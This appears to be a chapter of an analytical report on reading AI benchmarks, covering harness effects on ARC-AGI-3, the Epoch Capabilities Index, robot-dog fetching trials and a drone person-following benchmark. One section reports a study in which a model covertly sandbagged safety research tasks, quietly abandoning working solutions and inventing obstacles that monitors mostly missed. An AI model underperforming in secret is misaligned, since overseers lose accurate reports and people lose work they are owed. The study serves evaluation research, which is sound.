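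Changing a model's reasoning effort can change its score by more than a new generation does. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort on a later version of the index. Astra takes about 200 seconds to start answering at maximum effort and three seconds at low effort, so the low-effort score is the relevant one for a robot that has to react quickly.

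### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to work out both by trying things. Its score depends on whether it completes the levels and how many actions it uses. People can solve all the games. Before launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to establish how many actions people need.

A game takes many turns, so a model needs some way to keep what it has learned. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which supplies all the information needed to solve the game. The model can carry notes forward, but any reasoning it leaves out of them is lost. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations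 so that earlier work remains usable.

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapter, at about $19,000. Depending on the reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

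OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and a footnote explained that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW notes that the comparison spread widely without this caveat, including in its own coverage. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, with which Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That gain of about 55 points is still enormous for eight weeks. The other 37 of the advertised 92 points come from changing Astra's harness.

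This split would be different if Sol had also used the better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Three times 7.8% is about 23%, though OpenAI may have used a different set of games. If Sol would have scored about 23% in the adapter, the generation gain there would be about 77 points.

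Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands Agents' own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The two scores may not come from the same games. If the result holds up, an older model could already get a near-perfect score with suitable software around it, so such a score can't show that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.

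GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, repeated the pattern. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score on the adapted setup has barely risen since September because it was already near 100%. The score on the standard setup rose 7.6 points, so that setup is still useful for comparing generations.

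ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed its human standard for efficient learning. In the adapter at maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected that even successful models would need much more exploration than people. It also stresses that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A robot arm that repeats a movement exactly may still drop the cup the second time, so the games are at best partial evidence about how efficiently a model would learn in a kitchen.

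Turn limits can distort a comparison, as memory can. OpenAI built a test from software vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026, which were too recent for either model to have seen in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. However, Sol had often run into the test's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's lead is still large with that figure, but its score is just over three times Sol's rather than seven times.

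### Where the newer model scored lower

Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare two models' results for the same task, and their choices determine each model's Elo rating, a system also used in chess. Astra's rating was about 45 points lower, which by the standard Elo formula means judges would prefer its work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Sol also kept the highest rating of any model for how it presented documents in another office-work test.

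These falls may be due more to reduced effort than to reduced skill. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval-AA task, while Sol took 45 and two Claude models took 60. Training a model to work in fewer steps makes it cheaper and faster, but may also make it stop before a document is as good as it could be. Artificial Analysis doesn't establish that this caused the lower rating. Requiring Astra to keep working for as long as Sol did would help to test this.

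Models show little sign of progress at judging research, however. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

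Ninety-two pairs are too few to conclude that newer models have become worse judges. A model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests. The original 60% is at the edge of that range, and it is more likely to include some luck because it was the highest score among several models. The results do show that the best models were well behind people and that three later releases brought no visible improvement. During the same months, models went from weak to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

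### What a model can do and what it does in a test

A low score can also come from a model that doesn't try. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI varied the stated purpose of matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16% when it was research into making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

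Because the tasks were matched, a lack of programming skill does not easily explain the difference. Astra could complete at least 16% of the items, but under one description it completed at least a third fewer. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring. The company says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

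If a tester had given both models only the tasks framed as safety research, the result would have understated how well Astra can program, and the tester could not have known this from the score. A test score is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a model can do, provided that luck and cheating can be ruled out. Running the same task under several descriptions, as OpenAI did, is an easy way to check whether that limit is far too low.

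The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants the work done, because a model that could finish a job but quietly doesn't is no more useful on that job than a model that can't. The difference between the two models matters more for forecasting, because a missing skill may take several generations to develop, while a change in training or even in the wording of a request may be enough to recover a skill the model already has.

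Open refusals cause the same difficulty more visibly. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its comparison on three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. Counting refusals as failures would have produced very low scores that reflected Anthropic's safety rules more than the models' knowledge.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average has another weakness, which is that every model must take the same tests. Old models have usually never taken the new tests, and developers stop running new models on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds with the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gets around this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time:

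log(p/(1−p)) = α(C − D)

Here p is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Each model has one C, and each benchmark has its own D and α. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the available scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

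A model whose capability rises from 150 to 155 would gain different amounts on three benchmarks with difficulties of 140, 153 and 160, each with α at 0.2. Its score would go from 88% to 95% on the easiest benchmark, from 35% to 60% on the middle one, and from 12% to 27% on the hardest. The gains are 7, 25 and 15 points, even though the model has only one ability and it improved by one amount. Evidence that a model has improved unevenly therefore has to come from scores that differ from what the formula predicts, not from uneven gains in percentage points.

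Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Among models without such reasoning, the rate had been 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a line fitted to the models that held the record when they came out. The first line is based on 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the second on ten models without such reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

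It is less certain that reasoning models caused the whole acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated from the data when growth changed, and found that the growth rate had increased by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI describes this as roughly coinciding with their rise, and such date estimates are imprecise. The later analysis couldn't settle the question because it divided the models by type in advance. The comparison also assumes that a point means the same at 130 as at 160, which Lewis rejects.

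The index is much better at showing years of progress than the effect of one release. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over the eight weeks between Sol and Astra is about two points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Sol is almost six points wide, from 158.7 to 164.4. Astra came out just after the data for this analysis ends, but unless its gain was unusually large, its score would have been hard to distinguish from Sol's.

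### Whether scores rise together

The ECI formula assigns each model a single capability, so it produces one number whether or not models really have one general ability. Evidence for such an ability has to come from how scores vary between models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the combinations of scores that account for most of that variation. The one that accounted for the most was general capability, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do well on most others. The next separated models that were good at carrying out long tasks with software, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. Claude models were typical of the first group, hence the title.

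Astra's gains on all 31 tests in OpenAI's table fit the idea of a general ability, as does the correlation between the ECI and time horizons. But some of this agreement comes simply from time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and newer models are better at both chemistry and programming partly because developers have worked on both. A stricter test is to compare models released at about the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out 15 days apart and have almost the same ECI, yet OpenAI's table shows very different results on individual tests:

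| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 161.1 | 161.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 55.9% | 12.5% |

The FrontierMath gap is probably only four problems, and safety rules may have lowered Opus 5's score on SRE-Bench, which tests a skill that attackers use. The differences on ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench are stronger evidence that the models differ. The Claude model is also ahead on long computer tasks and behind on mathematics, which matches Burnham's description.

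Successive generations also provide a check on the formula, which implies that when a model improves, its log-odds on any two tests rise in a fixed ratio that is the same for every developer. From Sol to Astra, the log-odds rose by 1.8 on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific research tasks, and by 2.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the Terminal-Bench Science score rose from 21.4% to 52.6%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. At the same ratio, the FrontierMath score would have risen to about 97%, but it stayed at 87.8%. FrontierMath Tier 4 has so few problems that chance could explain part of the shortfall, but more likely Anthropic's update improved some skills and not others.

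Both views are therefore partly right. Most tests improve over a year or two, and a general factor describes that well. Over a single release, or on a single sub-task, specific strengths can easily outweigh the general factor. Astra's life-science score barely moved, while its score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. Someone who knew only that Astra scored a few index points higher than its predecessor could not have predicted either result.

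The general factor is based mostly on one kind of test, so applying it to robots requires a further inference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its index as primarily text-based and in English, and reports visual reasoning separately. A model's ability to judge distances, or to notice that its gripper has missed, hardly affects its score. Tests on robots are needed to show whether these skills improve at the same rate as the rest.

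## A robot dog: the same tasks in 2025 and 2026

In Anthropic's Project Fetch, people or a model try to make a Unitree Go2, a commercially available four-legged robot, fetch a beach ball. Anthropic ran the experiment with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and published a repeat of the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in June 2026. The newer model did most of the preparatory work alone and very quickly, but it still couldn't bring back the ball.

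### Two teams and one day

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four. None had much experience with robots. One team had access to Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. Anthropic chose ball fetching as the task because it looked hard enough to fill a day but not so hard that neither team would make progress.

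The tasks became harder as they went on. Teams began by steering the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog, read its camera and lidar, and write a program for steering it manually. Finally, they had to get the dog to find the ball and return it to a patch of fake grass without anyone steering.

| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
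|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Done | Done | Dropped |
| Connect to the camera | Done, after a hint | Done | Done |
| Connect to the lidar | Done, near the end of the day | Done | Done |
| Write a program for driving the dog | Done, faster than the other team | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball with that program | Done | Done | Dropped |
| Track the dog's position | Done, faster than the other team | Done | Done |
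| Detect the ball | Not done | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball autonomously | Not done | Nearly done | Not done |

On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long overall. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and discarded the easiest method. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

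Claude's help did not speed up every task. The team without Claude wrote its driving program sooner, although the program was awkward to use. It showed the operator occasional still images, while the other team's program streamed video. The team without Claude was also quicker at tracking the dog's position. The team with Claude had almost solved this task, but its plot was flipped. Instead of flipping it back, the team switched to a different approach, which failed, and then returned to fix the original bug.

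### Opus 4.7 without a team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck connecting to the robot, much as the team without Claude later did. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a follow-up with the same title, reports three trials with Opus 4.7. The model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, at maximum reasoning effort. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

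The researchers dropped two of the eight tasks. One required holding a physical controller, which a language model can't do. The other was fetching the ball with the model's driving program. A person would have steered, so the time would have measured that person's speed, but the researchers did confirm that the program worked.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) |
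|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for those four and ball detection | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, the model was about 19 times faster than the team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without it. Ball detection took the team with Claude 83 minutes and the model about two and a half (the second row minus the first). The model was faster even though it started with an outdated detection algorithm and had to work around it, which probably explains why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others.

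The people had struggled to choose between different ways of reading the sensors. Opus 4.7 quickly picked a good one, and much of its code worked at the first attempt. It completed the same five programming tasks with about a tenth of the code that the team with Claude wrote. Each person in that team worked with a separate copy of the model, often on a separate approach. Some also pursued side projects, such as a controller that obeyed typed instructions, so the comparison overstates how much less code Opus 4.7 needed for the tasks.

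### Closed-loop control and the runaway ball

In the final task, Opus 4.7 could position the dog behind the ball to knock it towards home. But it controlled the pushes poorly, and the ball did not reach home. With some practice, people steering the dog by hand had managed to nudge the ball back gently.

The people performed closed-loop control by hand. They watched the effect of each command and used any error to choose the next one. In open-loop control, the commands are fixed in advance and don't change in response to what the robot senses. The team with Claude demonstrated the risk of open-loop control in 2025, when it told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and the dog kept walking towards it until an organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. A program that checked the lidar as the dog walked and stopped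 it short of any obstacle would have closed the loop.

A ball needs closed-loop control because a small error in direction grows with distance. If the ball is five metres from home and every push is 10 degrees off, a single long push misses by almost 90 centimetres. If the dog instead pushes the ball about a metre at a time and aims again before each push, only the error in the last push remains, and the ball ends up less than 20 centimetres from home. But the dog has to find the ball after every push, walk round behind it and line up again.

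The corrections also have to be the right size. In the simplest case, a program measures the ball's error e, its distance to one side of the intended path, and makes a correction in proportion to it. The error after the correction is

e_next = (1 − K)·e

where K is the share of the error that the correction actually removes. If K is 0.5, an error of 20 centimetres shrinks to 10 and then to 5. If the ball reacts five times as strongly as the programmer expected, K becomes 2.5. The 20 centimetres then turn into 30 on the other side, followed by 45 on the first side, and the program makes matters worse with every correction. A beach ball is light and keeps rolling after contact, so a programmer can't easily work out the right correction without trying it. Delays add to the difficulty, because the program responds to where the ball was a moment ago.

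The model's slow thinking is probably not the main cause. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests on the same type of robot, models issued a direct command only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. That would be too slow to steer a rolling ball, but a program the model writes in advance can make corrections many times a second. The harder part is writing a program that makes the right corrections.

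Pushing a ball also gives the model much less useful feedback than programming does. A failed connection usually produces an error message, and the model can try again within seconds. After a bad push, the ball ends up across the room, and someone may have to put it back before the next try.

Claude has done much better at closed-loop control where it could measure each attempt automatically. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* describes work at QuEra Computing, a quantum computing company. Four engineers had spent months on a script that returned a laser to its correct setting after a disturbance. The script took 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time. Four copies of Claude reworked the process overnight, and it then took six seconds and worked 99.3% of the time in 700 blind trials. Claude also worked unattended for 16 hours to tune 12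 interdependent settings of a servo, a device that continually corrects its own error, and reduced the remaining error by 90%.

The laser results make it unlikely that closed-loop control is beyond these models in general. They are weaker evidence about control involving a ball on a floor, where a model has to judge the situation from images. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude kept repeating a software command to clear bubbles from a liquid until a person explained that the problem was physical. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the latest Claude models in December and found that they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often such mistakes would happen in ordinary use.

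### Why fast sub-tasks did not make a fast fetch

Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the best human team on the five tasks it finished, but its end-to-end success rate at fetching was still zero. Even if someone else completed that last step, the overall saving could be modest. If a skilled person needed eight hours to program autonomous fetching, the whole job would take about 12.4 hours, including the 264 minutes that the team with Claude needed for the other five tasks. With Opus 4.7 doing those five, the job would take 8.2 hours, only 1.5 times faster. A future model that finished them instantly would save 12 more minutes.

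Sub-tasks that work separately can also fail when combined. The team with Claude trained its detector to recognise green balls, and it worked well in testing. But when the team's green ball lay on the green fake grass that served as home base, the dog at first couldn't pick it out. Testing detection only on a bare floor would have missed this failure.

For the final task, the most informative comparison is with the four-person team that had Claude in 2025. By the end of the day, its dog could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but not bring it home. Opus 4.7 alone got roughly as far. This is a large gain, since its predecessor alone couldn't connect to the robot, but the furthest stage reached was about the same as in 2025.

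An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to fetch autonomously, so the hardware is good enough. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and better supporting software. The laser work makes this plausible, though Opus 4.7 did not achieve autonomous fetching in three trials.

### How far to trust the comparison

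The 2025 experiment is weak evidence that Claude doubled anyone's speed, because it had only one team in each group. In METR's timed software tasks, skilled people commonly differ in speed by a factor of about two. The volunteers were also unusual in using Claude every day. Those who lost access to it found this strange and expressed confusion twice as often as the other team. Programmers used to working without AI might well have been faster. But the hint made the team without Claude look better.

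These problems matter much less for the repeat, because ordinary variation between teams is very unlikely to produce a 19-fold difference. But the baseline is still a team of novices, and someone who had connected to a Go2 many times would need far less than three hours for the four shared tasks. The result therefore can't show that Opus 4.7 is 19 times faster than a robotics engineer.

The repeat also provides little evidence about reliability. Ilie and colleagues call Claude "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, and its times varied little between trials. But three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, by the Wilson interval.

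Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It designed the tasks, recruited its own staff, tested only its own models and judged the results. It left out Claude Mythos Preview, a more advanced model, because the experiment's set-up and the way the model was served would have made the comparison unfair. In Anthropic's favour, it settled on the tasks before it released Opus 4.7, and it reported the failed fetch. There is also little room for generous judging of whether a computer receives a camera's video. The more serious concern is that Anthropic chose the tasks, and most were the kind of programming tasks at which its models were improving fastest.

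Anthropic says the gains came from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. Outsiders can't check what went into the training, but the claim is believable for these tasks because finding the right software library, reading sensor data and running an object detector are all ordinary programming. The dog could already walk, and no task required the model to develop a new way of controlling the dog's legs. The result is good evidence that general progress in programming helps models set up a robot, but much weaker evidence that it helps them control a robot's movement.

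The claim will be harder to make about later models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a shared specification through which AI agents can operate laboratory and factory equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, called it the company's first step into this field. The standard is meant to cut the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. If a future robot test uses it, part of any improvement in connecting to the hardware will be due to the standard rather than the model.

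### Helping people first, working alone later

Anthropic calls the improvement people get from AI help "uplift", and argued in 2025 that uplift often comes before autonomy. After the 2026 repeat, Ilie and colleagues described a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work. They say the same sequence happened in cybersecurity.

The five finished tasks broadly fit this pattern. A team with Claude completed them in 2025, and ten months later the model needed a person only to plug in the laptop, start it and approve its steps. But the pattern doesn't predict when a task will move from one stage to the next, or show that the tasks with the most uplift will be the first that models can do alone. People were slower with Claude's help at writing the driving program and tracking the dog's position, yet Opus 4.7 later did both at least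 ten times faster than the human teams. Only the team with Claude came close to autonomous fetching, which the newer model still couldn't finish.

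## An indoor drone: five sub-tasks and fifteen models

Opus 4.7 finished most of the robot dog's sub-tasks but never brought back the ball, and Anthropic had only three trials to judge it by. A month later, in July 2026, the company published *Project Pilot*, which relied mainly on simulation so that models could attempt each sub-task many times. The models write software for a small four-rotor drone that has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The resulting benchmark is called Drone-Bench.

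Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built Drone-Bench in consultation with Anthropic and ran all the tests. Anthropic has no access to the benchmark, so it can't train its models on the tasks. This avoids a serious doubt raised by the robot dog results, for which Anthropic chose the tasks and judged the outcome itself. Andon chose surveillance deliberately. According to 世界新聞網's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language retelling of a report by the news site SFGATE, co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company tests harmful uses so that the public and policymakers know what models can do. He also says it has no contract with the US defence department. Some critics doubt the company's stated motives.

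### The sub-tasks and the baseline

Andon split the job into five sub-tasks. Programmers already know methods for all of them, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can pick a suitable method, adapt it to this drone and this office, and get it working.

| Sub-task | What the model's program has to do | Best result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles | About 47% of baseline |
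| Localize | Work out from the camera view where the drone is on the map | At or above baseline |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it | At or above baseline |
| Detect | Find the target person in the drone's video, given a photo of their face | At or above baseline |
| Follow | Keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance | At or above baseline |

Andon reproduced each sub-task in software, with its own inputs. Reconstruct provides videos of the office, and Localize provides video frames whose positions are already known. In Navigate, the controls are noisy, so the drone doesn't move exactly as the program commands, and the program has to correct for this during the flight. Follow provides boxes drawn around the target in each frame, like those a working detector would produce. The number of submissions is limited, so a model benefits from testing its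 program before submitting it.

To set the baseline, people at Andon worked with AI coding agents to write a program for each sub-task. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists. Their five programs together flew the real drone through the whole job, which is good evidence that a model matching them on every part could do the job too, at least in that office. Anthropic wanted a baseline with AI help because few programmers now work without it. A team of specialists could have set a higher baseline, and people without AI would probably have set a lower one. This level also matters because organisations will feel pressure to reduce human supervision once a model reliably matches competent people with modern tools.

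### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

The 15 models were released between May 2024 and July 2026. Eight came from OpenAI (GPT-4o in two versions, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), five from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8, and Fable 5) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Newer models generally did better on every sub-task. Models did best at Detect and Follow, and worst at Reconstruct and Localize. Claude Fable 5 had the best results overall and reached the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct.

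One likely reason for the difference is that a detector can process each video frame almost separately, so a mistake in one frame does little harm to the next. A map, however, has to be consistent across the whole office. A model also has no correct map to compare its own with, so it may not detect errors.

Fable 5 often checked its work when it could. In one run, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera from the grout lines between the floor tiles, to within four degrees of the true value. In another, it built a small simulation of the Follow test, seen from above, and tried out its program there before using up a submission. The simulation did not look much like the real test, but it exposed some easy bugs. Opus 4.7 lacked this kind of quick feedback when it was pushing a beach ball across a room.

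### What 47% of the baseline means

The figure for Reconstruct compares the model's program with the one that Andon's team wrote:

relative score = model's score / baseline program's score

Suppose Andon scored map accuracy from 0 to 1, and the baseline program got 0.90 and the model's program got 0.42. The model would then be at 47% of baseline. If Andon had written a worse baseline program that scored 0.60, the same model would be at 70%, although its maps would be no better.

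A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that 47 of every 100 attempts produce a usable map. There may be no usable maps at all, because a map has to reach a certain accuracy before a drone can navigate by it. Because the score isn't a success rate, converting it to log-odds would be meaningless, and so would multiplying the five scores to estimate the chance of completing the whole job. With the other four sub-tasks at 100%, the product would be 47%, but Fable 5 couldn't get the real drone from one room to another.

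The percentages also don't show which sub-task is hardest, because each percentage depends on how good a program Andon's team wrote for that sub-task. A model could score 100% on a sub-task because it is excellent at it, or because the team spent much less time on that program than on the others.

### How a mapping error reached the flight

When Fable 5 had to do the whole job on the real drone, it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Its map was faulty, which made its position estimates in the Localize sub-task unreliable too. In Navigate, it then planned a route through an opening that the map showed in the wrong place, and steered the drone there.

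Navigate is a closed loop that calls Localize throughout the flight and corrects any drift from the planned route. But it can only measure drift against the map, so it can't correct an error in the map itself. If a doorway is 90 centimetres wide and the map puts it half a metre to one side, a drone that follows its route perfectly will hit the wall.

In simulation, Fable 5 had reached the baseline on both Localize and Navigate. Those tests presumably supplied accurate maps, since its poor mapping would otherwise have hurt those results too. A score on a sub-task tested alone shows how well a model does when every earlier step has gone right, which is an optimistic assumption for a real flight.

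Detect and Follow use only the camera picture and the photo of the target, not the map. On these two sub-tasks, Fable 5 did noticeably better than the baseline program in the real flight too, and it kept closer to the person. The same model on the same drone was better than Andon's team at following someone, but it couldn't reach the next room to look for them.

### Best runs and average runs

Andon's charts of models' best runs look quite different from its charts of their average runs. Over ten simulated runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average run reached it on only three. Anthropic estimates that average runs trail best runs by about six months, since Fable 5's average in July roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the start of the year.

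Best-of-ten scores make a model that rarely passes look better than it is, but the best run has some practical value in this benchmark because the model produces a program. Someone could have a model write ten programs, test them in simulation and put only the best one on the drone. That works if the best program in simulation is also the best in the real office, and Fable 5's collision is a reason for caution about assuming so.

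If scores can go above 100%, a model can also reach the baseline on average while falling short of it in half its runs, for example with five runs at 130% and five at 70%. Anyone who needs nine runs in ten to reach the baseline would probably have to wait longer than six months. The six-month figure comes from a few sub-tasks in one office and a handful of leading models, so I would not expect it to apply unchanged to other robots.

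### Whether the sub-tasks gave warning

Anthropic argues that splitting a job into sub-tasks makes surprises less likely. Someone who watched only complete flights would see repeated failures and then sudden success, whereas following the sub-tasks would show several of them improving gradually and which one was still preventing success. In July, the company described accurate reconstruction as the one missing capability and expected the whole job to be within reach once a model had it.

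A test of this argument came within about two months. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported on September 21 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, with better results than a person assisted by AI on all five sub-tasks. So the July results had pointed to the right obstacle, reconstruction, but models did not overcome it very gradually. The best reconstruction score rose from 47% of baseline to more than 100% in that time. Much of the jump that the sub-tasks were meant to smooth out therefore reappeared in one of them. Identifying the obstacle also wasn't enough to predict when models would overcome it, which would require extrapolating the reconstruction scores.

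Suppose a model succeeds at each of four sub-tasks 95% of the time and at the fifth only 5% of the time. If the results are independent, it completes the whole job in 4% of attempts. If the fifth sub-task improves to 50%, the whole job rises to 41%, and if it improves to 95%, the whole job rises to 77%. Once only one sub-task is still unreliable, the whole job improves almost exactly as fast as that sub-task does. Measuring sub-tasks separately gives the most warning when several are still unreliable and improving at different speeds.

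A weak sub-task is much harder to see in an overall average. 世界新聞網 reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored above 90%, almost as high as code written by people. If this is an average over the five sub-tasks, it is a very small advance on July, because four scores of 100% and one of 47% already average 89%. A model could average 91% and still fly the drone into walls. The two press reports also differ on whether Astra beat the baseline or came close to it. Perhaps one used best runs and the other used averages.

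There is some evidence that the whole job now works on a real drone. The same article describes a video from Andon that opens with a request to ChatGPT to find a man and follow him. The drone then picks him out and follows him from room to room. The video shows that this can happen but not how often it succeeds, and whoever posted it could choose which flight to show.

Andon ran these tests in an easy setting, with a single office floor plan, a limited number of people and a slow-flying drone. It did not test outdoors or in large crowds. In another building, glass walls or a long row of identical doors might bring back the mapping problem. A faster drone would have less time to correct its mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and says assessing operational use would take more varied and realistic experiments.

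### Whether the drone needs a map first

A reader of Andon's announcement objected that the five steps are too rigid. A person looking for someone in an unfamiliar building starts walking, avoids obstacles as they come up, and forms a rough idea of the layout on the way, without surveying the building first. If a drone could do the same, it would not need an accurate map before taking off, and the low score on Reconstruct would have made models look further from the goal than they were.

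Andon replied that the alternative is to let the model choose each movement as it goes, such as flying forward three metres or turning 25 degrees. It had found that models were very bad at this and that it made the drone far too slow to follow anyone. A later test on a real car supports the point about speed. auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* reports that only one of four general models, GPT-6 Astra, managed to steer a Toyota Corolla round a course of cones by successive commands, and that it averaged about 1.5 km/h.

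That is a good reason not to have the model steer, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A model could write a program that explores and avoids obstacles without a finished map, and that program would run at full speed. Drone-Bench can't show whether models would be better at this, because it scores only the five parts that Andon prescribed. Andon's design needs all five, but a model might find a way to follow a person round an office without the slowest sub-task. A forecast based on that sub-task would then be too pessimistic.

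### Holder's DroneBench

A few months before Andon's benchmark appeared, the aerospace engineer Josh Holder published a separate one with almost the same name. Holder's DroneBench concentrates on the mathematics of control, which engineers have used for decades, and has four tasks:

- working out how an unknown system responds to commands, and then controlling it;
- estimating a drone's position and speed from infrequent sensor readings, including periods when a sensor drops out;
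- writing a controller that flies a simulated drone from one point to another, even if its weight or motor strength differs somewhat from what the program expects;
- training a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into movements, to go where an arrow in a picture points.

The model could write code, run it and submit it for scoring. It had a general description of the requirements but could not see the scoring program. Depending on the task, it had 15 to 30 submissions and a time limit of 7.5 minutes to three hours.

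Claude improved from about 20% to about 60% on these tasks in three months, between its 4.5 and 4.6 generations. That is a gain of 1.8 in log-odds, similar to GPT-6 Astra's gain over its predecessor on some of the tests where it improved most. The older models already knew most of the theory. On the first task, Sonnet 4.5 often misjudged what kind of system it had and tried settings more or less at random, while the 4.6 models quickly formed a hypothesis and searched systematically. On the second, older models tended to make one or two crucial mistakes and never find them.

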